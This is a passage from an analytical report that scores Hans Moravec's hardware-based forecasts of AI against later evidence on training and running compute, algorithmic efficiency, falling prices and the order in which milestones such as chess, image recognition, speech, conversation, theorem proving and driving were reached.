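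Training compute doesn't change the scores for running compute, because a finished model doesn't repeat its training each time someone uses it. As Moravec expected, copying a model spreads its training compute across the copies. Divided among a million copies, Llama's training comes to 3.8 × 10^19 FLOPs per copy, or about four and a half days of computing at the whole-brain figure.

### A lifetime or evolution?

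The factory forecast was about machines. To compare their training with a person's, we need to decide when a person's training begins.

If the brain's training begins at birth, 30 years at 10^14 operations per second comes to about 10^23 operations. This estimate is high because it counts everything the brain does in that time as learning. On single tasks, the machines seem to need less training compute than the brain. At 10^12 FLOP/s for vision, a child's visual system would match ResNet-152's training total in about four months. At the same rate for speech, a child would match Deep Speech 2's total in eight to ten months.

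Language models take more compute to train than the estimate for a human lifetime. GPT-3 used three times the 30-year total, and Llama used about 400 times. The difference in data is even larger. At four tokens per second, a person would have to listen non-stop for more than 120,000 years to hear as much language as Llama processed in training.

One objection is that a newborn's brain is already the product of evolution, while a network usually starts with random weights. Moravec estimated that natural intelligence took at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including all the failures. He wanted to show that engineers could manage a similar search, and he didn't convert the number into compute. As a rough illustration, if each experiment were one animal living for a month with a housefly's brain, which he rated at 100 MIPS, the total would be about 3 × 10^32 operations, half a million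 times Grok 4's training compute.

This is too loose to test anything, because every existing training run is far below it. It also counts the wrong work, because survival for most of those animals depended on their legs, guts and immune systems as well as their brains, and their genes could pass on very little of what they had learned. Moravec noted that the human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. It can specify the brain's general layout and perhaps some rules for learning, but not most of its connections.

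AI developers also choose a network's design and learning method before the final run, and the published totals leave out the experiments behind those choices. Those experiments correspond most closely to evolution and the final run to a lifetime, so a lifetime is the fairer comparison for the totals in the table, though it favours the brain somewhat because a child inherits more useful structure than a network does. The later retina research supports a range of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which comes to between 10^22 and 10^24 operations over 30 years. Llama's training used about 40 times the top of that range, a near miss, and about 4,000 times the bottom.

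## How should algorithmic progress change the scores?

Moravec gave one number for each level of ability, but the compute needed to reach a fixed level keeps falling as programs improve. The first image system to reach human level needed about 60 times his figure for human vision, while a network published four years later needed at most one-fiftieth of it. A fair score must therefore give both the compute used by the first program to reach a level and the least compute known to reach it. By this standard, his whole-brain figure holds as an upper limit for all four tasks, but how well his single-task figures score depends heavily on when the compute is measured.

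### How researchers measure the fall

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick one score on one test, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that minimum falls. Usually few models reach any given score, so one unusual pair can distort the estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall about 240-million-fold (5^12).

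The alternative is to fit an equation that predicts performance from compute, data and release date. The date term then shows how much less compute a later model needs for the same performance. This method uses every model in the data set, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the equation. Epoch AI's study of language models assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which co-author Anson Ho now calls clearly false.

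The best-known result from the direct method is now history. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, started from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later networks on the same ImageNet pictures and noted when each one matched AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. AlexNet took 90 passes through the pictures. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four and used about half as much compute per picture:

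(90 ÷ 4) × (0.77 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 44

The compute needed to train a model to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold in seven years, while Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient. The 44-fold figure depends on how long AlexNet is trained. It had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. But Hernandez and Brown thought 44-fold probably understated progress in vision, because AlexNet was itself a large advance over older methods and they had no easy way to measure how much compute that advance had saved.

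Epoch AI's researchers found faster progress than OpenAI, whose result comes to 1.7-fold per year. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* cites a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimated that the compute needed for image networks fell by 0.4 powers of ten per year, or 2.5-fold. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the same rate for image classification, as a halving time of nine months. Over seven years, 2.5-fold per year compounds to about 600-fold, compared with 44-fold at OpenAI's rate.

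*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved roughly every eight months for language models up to 2023. Estimated progress is faster for newer models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of AI, tracked the models that reached each level of performance with the least training compute between 2023 and 2025.

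| Estimate | Models | Fall in training compute per year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | Fixed accuracy |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | 2.5-fold (80% interval 1.8 to 6) | Fitted equation |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | Fitted equation |
| MIRI | Language, 2023–2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | Fixed score |
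| Epoch AI, best guess | Language, recent | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | Judgement from published estimates |

A tenfold gain in training efficiency every year is hard to explain by better network designs alone. Ho pointed out that this rate would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient to train as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look that different. He thought much of the gain came from better training data, some of it generated by larger models. DistilBERT, a small network trained to copy the larger network BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities for 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

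### Do the gains depend on scale?

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress suggests that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every model size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, they cut compute by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes brought the total saving to about 76-fold. The Epoch AI study implied a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

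Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of text prediction, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to the training budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOPs, and got a total gain of 3,360 times. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

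The largest transformer tested had only 29 million weights, so the 3,360 figure depends on extending the curves over several powers of ten. The measured range is still enough to show the problem with using a single rate. The rate also depends on the baseline. A series of growing mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but keeps a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

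Multiplying the compute used in the first success at a task by an average rate of progress would give a poorly supported estimate. The lowest known compute for the task has to come from an actual program that performs at the required level.

### Training, running and price

Moravec's figures are for running compute, which can fall much more slowly than training compute. EfficientNet-b0 matched AlexNet with 1/44 of the training compute, but it still needs half as much compute to classify a picture. ShuffleNet, designed for mobile devices, did better, cutting the running compute at AlexNet's level 18-fold in five years. At the accuracy of ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, EfficientNet-b0 cut it tenfold in three and a half years. Both rates are a little under twofold per year. But ResNet-50 was still less accurate than humans, with a top-5 error of 7.1% in this comparison against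 the human 5.1%.

Algorithmic progress can move training and running compute in opposite directions. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that teaching language models to reason before answering was worth a tenfold increase in training compute. But the resulting models generate far more tokens per answer, so they take more compute to run.

Price is a still less direct measure, because it includes hardware costs and the seller's profit. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell about 13-fold per year. For example, one of OpenAI's o3 models scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

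Hardware explains about a sixth of the fall in price on a logarithmic scale. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price fell six times as fast as the price of computing. If they are comparing growth rates, computing got about 1.5 times cheaper per year, because the sixth root of the 13-fold yearly fall is about 1.5. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* supports this rate. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 gives 37 times as much performance per dollar as its 2016 P100, which is also about 1.5-fold per year.

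Pricing probably explains a larger part. The price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold per year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold per year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium at first and then lose it to competition. If the premium is gone after two years, dividing 4.7 by 1.5 to remove the effect of better hardware leaves about threefold per year for more efficient models and software. *The Price of Progress* (2025) used a different method and also found about threefold per year after removing the effects of competition and hardware, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

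The 13-fold fall in price then divides into factors of roughly 1.5 for hardware, 3 for efficiency, and almost 3 for pricing and anything else. These figures are approximate because the studies cover different models and years, and efficiency gains may come fastest just after a breakthrough. The threefold efficiency gain is also larger than the fall in running compute, because software that keeps a chip busy more of the time lowers the price without removing any operations.

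The price of matching a score can fall much more than the compute required. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports that matching GPT-4's 2023 score on a set of unusual coding tasks once cost about $0.60 and now costs $0.0014 with Llama-3.3-70B, a drop of about 430-fold. If GPT-4 has the 1.8 trillion weights given in one unconfirmed report, the number of active weights fell at most 26-fold.

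The answer also depends on which prices are measured. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices from across the market and found that they fell only about twofold per year for models of equal quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model at each level, which may explain much of the difference.

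Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The later model used about a ninth as many tokens, but each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only to about a third.

### The corrected scores

The table shows how much compute, in MIPS, each task took when it first succeeded, the smallest amount known to be enough, and the ratio between the two. Champion-level chess and conversation can be tested only against the whole-brain ceiling.

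| Task | Moravec's figure | First success | Least known | Ratio | Score at first success | Score at least known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, grandmaster | 10,000 | 12,000 | At most 68 | At least 180 | Hit | Miss, figure too high |
| Chess, champion | 100 million (ceiling) | 3 million | 68 | 44,000 | Ceiling holds | Ceiling holds |
| Naming objects in pictures | 1 million | About 60 million | 10,000–20,000 | 3,000–6,000 | Near miss, figure too low | Near miss, figure too high |
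| Telephone speech | 1 million (derived) | 1–12 million | 42,000–3 million, almost at human level | 4–24 | Hit over nearly all the range | Hit or near miss |
| Clear read speech | 1 million (derived) | 7,000 | 7,000 | 1 | Miss, figure too high | Miss, figure too high |
| Short conversation | 100 million (ceiling) | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | 1 | Ceiling holds | Ceiling holds |

Better algorithms can only strengthen the case for the ceiling of 100 million MIPS, because once one program has matched people with less compute than that, no later program can undo the result. The estimates of how much compute a task needs are less secure. The grandmaster figure changes from a close hit to a miss, though it would still barely count as a hit if the lowest compute known to be enough for champion-level play were 1,000 MIPS, the cautious end of the range.

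A ratio of 1 means only that the first system is also the smallest one with a known result, so the scores for speech and language are provisional. If the running compute for telephone speech fell as fast as it did for images, tenfold every three and a half years, a 2026 system would need about 1/700 of what Microsoft's 2016 system used, or roughly 1,400 to 17,000 MIPS. The speech budget would then be a near miss or a miss, but the results on scale are a reason to distrust projections of this kind.

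Smaller models are probably already good enough for conversation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models. The measures include LMArena, where people compare chatbots' answers. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold about 40 billion weights at half a byte each. Even if every weight is active, such a model needs about 320,000 MIPS at talking pace, a tenth of what Llama-3.1-405B needs. The table still uses the larger number because a good LMArena rating isn't the same as passing a Turing test.

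The ratios also measure more than algorithmic progress. For images, the compute needed to run a network at a fixed accuracy fell about tenfold in three and a half years. At that rate, it would have fallen about 14-fold in the four years between the first success and EfficientNet-B2, but the actual ratio is 3,000 to 6,000. Most of the remaining factor of 200 to 400 probably comes from the 2015 team's wasteful use of extra networks and picture sizes rather than from better algorithms.

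The ratio also depends on how long programmers have had to improve on the first success. Stockfish 8 appeared 19 years after Deep Blue. After six years, when Deep Junior drew with Kasparov on about 15,000 MIPS, the ratio for chess was only 200. Comparisons between tasks should use a similar delay for each, perhaps five years after the first success, though the first success in conversation is too recent for that.

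### Which compute should Moravec's figures match?

Moravec meant his estimate for "very efficient programs", which favours scoring it against the least compute known to be enough for each task, since a wasteful first attempt can't be used to test a claim about efficient programs. By this standard, his published figures for grandmaster chess and vision were both too high, although the vision figure covers much more than naming objects.

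But "efficient" can't reasonably mean the best program anyone will ever write. Moravec took his 100 instructions per edge detection from the robot-vision programs of his time. If someone had found a way to detect edges with ten instructions, the same calculation would have given 10 million MIPS for the brain. His estimate therefore depends on the programs of its time, just as the measured compute does. Comparing it with programs written 20 years later applies a stricter standard of efficiency than the one he used for his conversion factor.

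Moravec also used his estimate to predict when machines would have the hardware to match people. That forecast should be compared with the first machine to match people at a task. Someone waiting for a grandmaster-level chess machine would have cared about the first one, not about a program that did the same job decades later on a slower computer. The grandmaster figure and the derived budget for telephone speech do well on this comparison, though both have other weaknesses as tests.

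First-success compute can be misleading here too, because a machine can pass a test without working at human speed. The 60 million MIPS for the image system of February 2015 assumes ten pictures per second, but the contest didn't require that speed. A single Titan X graphics card, with a peak speed of under 7 million MIPS, could in principle have classified all 100,000 test pictures in about 25 hours. Human-level accuracy could therefore arrive well before the hardware for human-level speed. This matters less for a chess match or a conversation, because someone is waiting for the machine to respond.

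The smallest amount of compute known to be enough for a task is the better test of how much computing the task needs, as long as the score is dated, since better algorithms can lower that amount. For testing a predicted date, it is better to use the first success, provided the machine had to keep up with a person.

### Did faster computers help find the better algorithms?

Crediting the whole ratio to better ideas assumes that researchers would have had those ideas on slower machines, which is doubtful for some of the most efficient programs. EfficientNet's designers used architecture search, in which a computer tries many possible networks. Hernandez and Brown note that such searches add to the total compute used in development, but their figures count only the final training run. Stockfish's programmers also relied on fast computers for their test games.

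Large language models have helped in a similar way by producing training data for small ones. Researchers may also overlook a good design in small tests if its advantage grows with compute, so Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and described many ideas that looked good in small tests but failed in large ones.

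Moravec's main evidence was the history of AI. Between 1960 and 1990 computing power became far cheaper, but AI researchers also had to use cheaper machines. They used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so a typical program had about 1 MIPS throughout. By 1997 it had over 100 MIPS, and machines were suddenly reading text and recognising speech. This fits his view that hardware limited progress, but researchers had also had 30 years to improve their methods, and the history doesn't show how much each contributed.

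The statistical studies have the same problem. Models with better algorithms have usually had more compute too, so a fitted equation can attribute the effect of one to the other. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might cut the estimated progress in language models by about a factor of ten. However, Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

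Some of the reduction in computing needs probably came from earlier spending on compute, though nobody has measured how much. Chess and image recognition give each side some support in the dispute between McCarthy and Moravec. Good enough programs needed much less computing power than the first successful machines used, but the people who wrote those programs used much faster computers to find them.

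## Did the milestones fall in the predicted order?

Moravec was right that chess would come before seeing, hearing and conversation, but his order was wrong in two places. Machines learned to hold a short conversation before they could do advanced mathematics, which he had placed much earlier in the order. This also happened before anyone had built even the simplest of the general-purpose robots he forecast. The amount of compute used to run the first successful machines doesn't explain the order of the four main milestones.

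### The landscape and the ladders

In his 1998 paper, Moravec imagined a "landscape of human competence", where height stands for how good people are at something. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the highest peaks. Growing computer power is a flood that began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks, and had reached the foothills by 1998. He thought that at that rate it would cover the peaks by about 2048.

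The landscape gives an order without any compute figures. Moravec's ladder of robot-vision tasks gives both.

| MIPS | Task | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tracking a white line or spot | Thirty years of computer vision |
| 10 | Following complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 | Following roads | Long trips by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
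| 1,000 | A coarse sense of three-dimensional space | Several stereo-vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 | Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The lower rungs describe what programs had already done, so they can't count as forecasts. The 1,000-MIPS rung was partly a forecast, and it proved correct. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* reports that by 2000 a program running at 1,000 MIPS could add more than one camera view per second to a detailed map of a room, fast enough for slow travel indoors.

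Moravec continued the ladder with robots that would match animals. His 1999 article *Rise of the Robots* gave one set of figures, which he revised in 2003.

| Robot comparable to | MIPS, 1999 | Date, 1999 | MIPS, 2003 | Date, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | 10,000 | 2020 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | – | 300,000 | About 2033 |
| Monkey | 5 million | – | 10 million | About 2043 |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | 300 million | About 2053 |

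The lizard robot would be as big as a person and able to do almost any simple chore once someone had programmed it. The mouse robot would learn from reward and punishment, the monkey robot would rehearse actions in a mental simulation of the world, and only the human-level robot would reason abstractly.

In 1991, Moravec expected a thousandfold rise in computer power to make reptile-like robots possible within a decade. He later moved the date for a lizard robot from about 2001 to 2010, and then to 2020. In a 2003 article, he also tripled his estimate of the compute needed for a human-level robot, although he still put the brain at almost 100 million MIPS.

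### The record

| Ability | Place in the landscape | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lowland | By about 1950 |
| Chess | Foothill | 1997 |
| Naming objects in pictures | No label, but part of seeing | 2015 |
| Telephone speech | No label, but part of hearing | 2016 to 2017 |
| Short conversation | Part of social interaction, a peak | 2025 |
| Advanced theorem proving | Foothill | 2025 to 2026 |
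| Almost any simple chore | Needs locomotion and hand-eye coordination, both peaks | Not by 2010 or 2020 |

The first five rows are in the predicted order if seeing and hearing belong between the foothills and the peaks. Moravec did not label them in the 1998 paper, but in 1999 he named recognition and navigation as tasks at which computers were no match for people.

The contrast between chess and physical skill was especially sharp in 1997. That year, Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and 40 teams entered the first RoboCup, a football tournament for robots. The organisers had made the field a uniform green and the ball bright orange. Even so, Moravec recalled that just finding the ball and pushing it in any direction was a major accomplishment.

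Conversation fits the order in Moravec's landscape less clearly. A five-minute typed chat is a small part of social interaction, so the 2025 Turing test result doesn't mean that machines match people at all of it. But machines did match people at that part while people were still ahead on some of the tasks Moravec placed lower in the landscape.

### From Robbins to Riemann

Theorem proving has no single milestone date. In 1996 EQP, a program at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec counted it with Deep Blue as a sign that his flood had reached the foothills, and noted that the proof seemed creative to mathematicians who examined it.

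EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, executing about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions. Deep Blue used about four times as many on a typical move. A computer at Moravec's whole-brain figure would complete EQP's run in a second and a half.

Most of the advanced results came almost thirty years later. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, according to the timeline of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A month later OpenAI released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

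The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files, or about 17 million lines of Lean, in the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified a day after the proof's release that both the statement and the proof are correct.

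Moravec's landscape implied that machines would prove the Robbins conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis at about the same time as they reached champion-level chess. The Robbins proof did arrive around then, but the Riemann proof came 29 years after Deep Blue's win and a year after machines passed a Turing test.

The reason is probably that, in the terms of Hanson's 1998 objection, computing power limited the search for a proof of Robbins's conjecture, while knowledge limited the argument for the Riemann hypothesis. Robbins's conjecture involves a few short equations, so a program can look for a proof by combining them repeatedly, much as a chess program tries moves. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument for the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which a program would need to have learned first. Proving theorems from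 a large body of mathematics therefore belongs with language, because models learned the mathematics from text.

Giving each ability a single height also leaves out how long machines take to get from a weak human level to the best human level. Chess programs took about forty years to go from beginner to champion. Theorem proving took even longer, since Herbert Gelernter's program was already proving school geometry theorems in 1959.

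### From Navlab to the driverless taxi

Driving shows a similar gap between a first demonstration and human level. In October 1995 the Navlab V crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego, driving itself more than 95% of the time. Moravec reported that its navigation system ran on a 25-MIPS laptop. That is a quarter of the 100 MIPS his ladder gives for following roads, close enough to count as a correct prediction.

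But a person may have driven 5% of the way, or more than 200 of the roughly 4,500 kilometres, and a taxi that needs this much help still needs a driver on board.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held desert races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 no vehicle got further than 12 kilometres along a course of about 230. A year later, five vehicles finished a course of similar length. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, carried six 1.6-gigahertz processors, which could together run at roughly 10,000 to 30,000 MIPS, enough to match a lizard by Moravec's 2003 figures. The desert had no traffic, though, so the race tested only part of what a driver does.

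By 2026, driverless taxis were an ordinary service in some cities. Alphabet's Waymo operated in 14 of them by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and provided about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The fleet had roughly 4,000 cars, but Stumpf noted in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo also needs teleoperators to assist the cars from a distance.

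These cars carry far more computing power than Stanley did. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes an onboard computer that includes chips the company designed. Several competitors use Nvidia's Thor chip, and Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* reports that one of them, Tensor, is putting eight in each car. Nvidia rates each Thor chip at about 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which is about ten times Moravec's figure for the whole brain.

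Driving may need less computing power than that. Carmakers install spare capacity and backup systems for safety, a car monitors every direction at once, and operations on 8-bit numbers are simpler than most of the operations counted elsewhere in this report. Still, none of the four main milestones used a computer this fast. If engineers try for years to make driverless cars work with much less and fail, driving will be the first task to provide evidence against the whole-brain figure as an upper limit.

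A Thor chip is about 40 million times as fast as Navlab's laptop. Moravec's ladder gives the computing power needed to follow a road most of the time, and most of the later increase went into handling the remaining cases.

### The missing lizard

Robots that do chores have fallen further short of the forecast than cars have. Moravec correctly expected small vacuum cleaners to be the first robots with a mass market. But the lizard robot didn't arrive by 2010 or 2020, even though computers of 10,000 MIPS were cheap well before 2020. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence* counts close to 4 million industrial robots in use and describes how hard it is to get them to work outside factories.

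Moravec also got the order wrong in his robot forecast. He expected abstract reasoning to come last, when engineers combined reasoning programs with robots that already understood the physical world. He told Hanson that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence from the conscious surface of thought alone. This was a fair criticism of hand-written programs. But language models learned to reason and converse from text, which is mostly a record of that surface, before any robot could do the housework he expected of lizard-level robots.

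Moravec said his claim that computer power was the main obstacle would be proved wrong if people eventually found skills that robots couldn't learn even with enough power to match a whole brain. Robots have had computers that fast for only a few years, so the chores they still fail at are weak evidence against it so far. A lack of training data is a more likely cause of these failures. Developers can collect trillions of words from the internet, but hardly any records of the forces a hand applies when it folds a shirt.

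Moravec therefore seems to have been right to rank locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the hardest abilities for machines to match, but it was a mistake to treat them as steps toward reasoning.

### Ranking the four tasks by compute

If the compute needed to run a system determined the order of the milestones, the tasks that needed the least should have come first. The table compares the milestone dates with three measures of compute.

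| Task | Date | First success (MIPS) | Least known (MIPS) | Training (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, champion | 1997 | 3 million | 68 | None |
| Naming objects in pictures | 2015 | About 60 million | 10,000–20,000 | At least 2.4 × 10^19 |
| Telephone speech | 2016 | 1–12 million | 42,000–3 million (almost human level) | About 2 × 10^19 for Deep Speech 2, a smaller system |
| Short conversation | 2025 | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | 3.8 × 10^25 |

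First-success compute predicts the order no better than chance. If we use 4 million MIPS for telephone speech, the tasks rank from least to most compute as chess, conversation, speech and images. The task with less compute was achieved first in three of the six possible pairs. Chess, conversation and speech are also too close in compute to rank with any confidence.

Whether chess used less compute than image recognition depends on how fast the image system has to work. If it has to handle ten pictures per second, chess seems to have used less. At the human testers' pace of one picture per minute, the image system would need only about 100,000 MIPS, a thirtieth of Deep Blue's speed. At that pace, chess used more compute and still came 18 years earlier.

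Ranking the milestones by the least compute known to achieve each one gives exactly the order in which they fell. The comparison isn't fair, though, because programmers have had more time to lower the figures for the older milestones. Six years after Deep Blue's win, Deep Junior used 15,000 MIPS, which is level with EfficientNet-B2.

The milestones also fell in order of training compute, with images and speech roughly tied. This is better evidence, because developers must pay for training before a system can succeed. But training runs grew enormously over these years, so a later system would probably have used more training compute regardless of what the task required.

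### Would ordinary AI computers have been fast enough?

Moravec explained the order by the hardware that AI programs had access to. He argued that they stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, and that the power available to them then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS in 1998. If that doubling had continued, AI programs would have run at the following speeds.

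| Speed | Year at yearly doubling | Task that first succeeded at this speed | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million MIPS | 2011 | Chess | 1997 |
| 60 million MIPS | 2015 | Naming objects in pictures | 2015 |
| 1–12 million MIPS | 2009 to 2013 | Telephone speech | 2016 |
| 3.2 million MIPS | 2011 | Short conversation | 2025 |

The projection was reasonable for hardware. A workstation with four of the Titan X graphics cards sold in 2015 had a peak speed of about 27 million MIPS, within a factor of three of the projection. The projected year was exactly right for images, though the first image system didn't have to process ten pictures per second. Speech came a few years later than projected, and conversation 14 years later. Only chess came early, which Moravec explained by sponsorship.

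### Did sponsors put chess first?

Moravec wrote that winning chess machines brought their makers millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored computer chess after 1960. Other AI researchers couldn't afford such machines. Moravec told Hanson that only a few exceptional areas of AI had had more than 1 MIPS. Chess programs ran on Control Data and Cray supercomputers while the makers tested the machines before shipping them to weapons laboratories.

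The figures for chess machines support Moravec. The next table converts their search speeds to MIPS using his average of 16,000 instructions per position, except for Chess 4.8, which ran on an 18-MIPS computer.

| Year | Chess machine | MIPS | Typical AI program (MIPS) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Chess 4.8 | 18 | 1 | 18 times |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,600 | 1 | 2,600 times |
| 1990 | Deep Thought | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 times |
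| 1997 | Deep Blue | 3 million | About 250 | 12,000 times |

*AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart of the computers used in AI up to 2000, credits this advantage to researchers who built hardware specially for chess, as well as to sponsors. Four graduate students were enough to build Deep Thought. Chess suits special chips because its rules are short and never change. Robotics researchers tried to build special machines for vision too, but Moravec told Hanson that these took about five years to become usable, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

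Hardware doesn't explain every difference in performance. In 1958 the first full chess program and Arthur Samuel's checkers program both ran on an IBM 704. Samuel's program learned to score positions and went on to beat a Connecticut checkers champion, while the chess program "played atrociously". Checkers is a simpler game, and Samuel's method was probably better.

The best way to test the sponsorship explanation is to estimate when computers would have reached human level at chess without sponsors. By 2005 Shredder 9 had passed human level on a rating list while running on an ordinary desktop processor, so sponsors and special chips brought the milestone forward by about eight years. The true figure may be higher, because the desktop programmers had learned from the sponsored machines. But chess came 18 years before image recognition, and the other ten years of that lead need a different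 explanation.

Image recognition needed a large training run, whereas chess did not, because programmers could write down the rules and much of what a good player knows. At 500 MIPS, the speed of a typical AI program in 1998, training just the largest network in the first successful image system (2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs) would have taken about 1,500 years. The largest supercomputers of that year ran at a few million MIPS, and one running at 3 million could in principle have done it in about 93 days. A sponsor might have paid for that computing, but the project would still have failed because nobody had yet collected the 1.2 million labelled pictures it needed.

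A 500-MIPS computer could have classified a picture with a trained EfficientNet-B2 in two to four seconds. Moravec was right that a shortage of computing power held image recognition back, but the shortage was in training, which his MIPS figures don't include. Conversation was even further out of reach, since the same 3-million-MIPS supercomputer would have needed about 400,000 years to train Llama-3.1-405B.
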